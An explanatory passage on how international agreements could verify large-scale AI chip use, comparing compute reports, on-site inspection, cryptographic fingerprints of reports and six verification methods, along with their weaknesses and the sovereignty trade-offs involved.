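Scher and colleagues point out that nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, such as START, left verification to the two parties and required each to accept procedures that reassured the other. The agreement they propose also leaves room for separate American and Chinese checks.

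### What inspection would have to add

Inspectors could look for Country B's missing report by comparing the provider's reports with its chip capacity. If the provider's 10,000 chips appear in no report, they may have been idle, or used by several customers that each stayed below the reporting floor. Electricity records could rule out idleness, and billing records could help check whether several customers used the chips.

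Baker and colleagues describe six ways of verifying large-scale use of AI chips. The middle column of the table applies them to compute reports.

| Method | What it could add to compute reports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features built into chips | A record of what each chip did | Countries may not trust the chips' makers, and may have to replace insecure chips |
| Devices that intercept data between chips | A check that the chips did the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
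| Power meters and other sensors | A check that the declared work adds up to the expected total | The analysis probably needs a separate cluster that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programs | Warnings of false reports and hidden data centers | They depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in the official account | Some people can lie without being caught |
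| National intelligence | Evidence that needs no cooperation from the other side | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three methods until researchers have made much more progress. The other three could start with relatively little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work.

Scher and colleagues would begin by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. Remote checks are not enough on their own, because inspectors first need to know where the chips are, and an owner could refuse to install the required software. Occasional visits would be a weak substitute. If a country had 100 large data centers and inspectors visited 20 at random, they would have a 20% chance of reaching the site that filed a false report if there were only one. If there were five, the chance of reaching at least one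 would be 68%.

A central registry would give inspectors all the reports before they visited a site. Inspectors would also need a list of each country's data centers and chips. With a national network, they would need the same list and would also have to check that the national authority's copy of each report matched what the provider had originally filed.

When a report arrives, the authority could send the other members its cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the report that would change if anybody edited the text. The other members could not read the report from the fingerprint, but their inspectors could later use it to confirm that the report they were shown was the original. The fingerprint would not help if the report was false from the start.

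Inspections would reduce national control much more than a registry. An agency that stores reports sees a customer's name and a few numbers, whereas an inspector in a data center may be close to the models, data and code. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose sensitive information and concentrate power. They suggest limiting verification to uses of thousands of chips over several months, choosing methods that keep the contents confidential, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A government that rejected a central registry to protect its secrets might find inspections even harder to accept.

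The right to refuse would also have to be narrower than in FIU.net. Baker and colleagues note that the members of an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or make it a violation in itself. They could not do this if the agreement let a country refuse whenever it cited national security. A workable rule might let a country withhold a military customer's name and purpose, but not the amount of compute or access to the site. The rule would also need to remove the American and Chinese veto over inspections in Scher and colleagues' agreement, or at least treat its use as grounds for suspicion.
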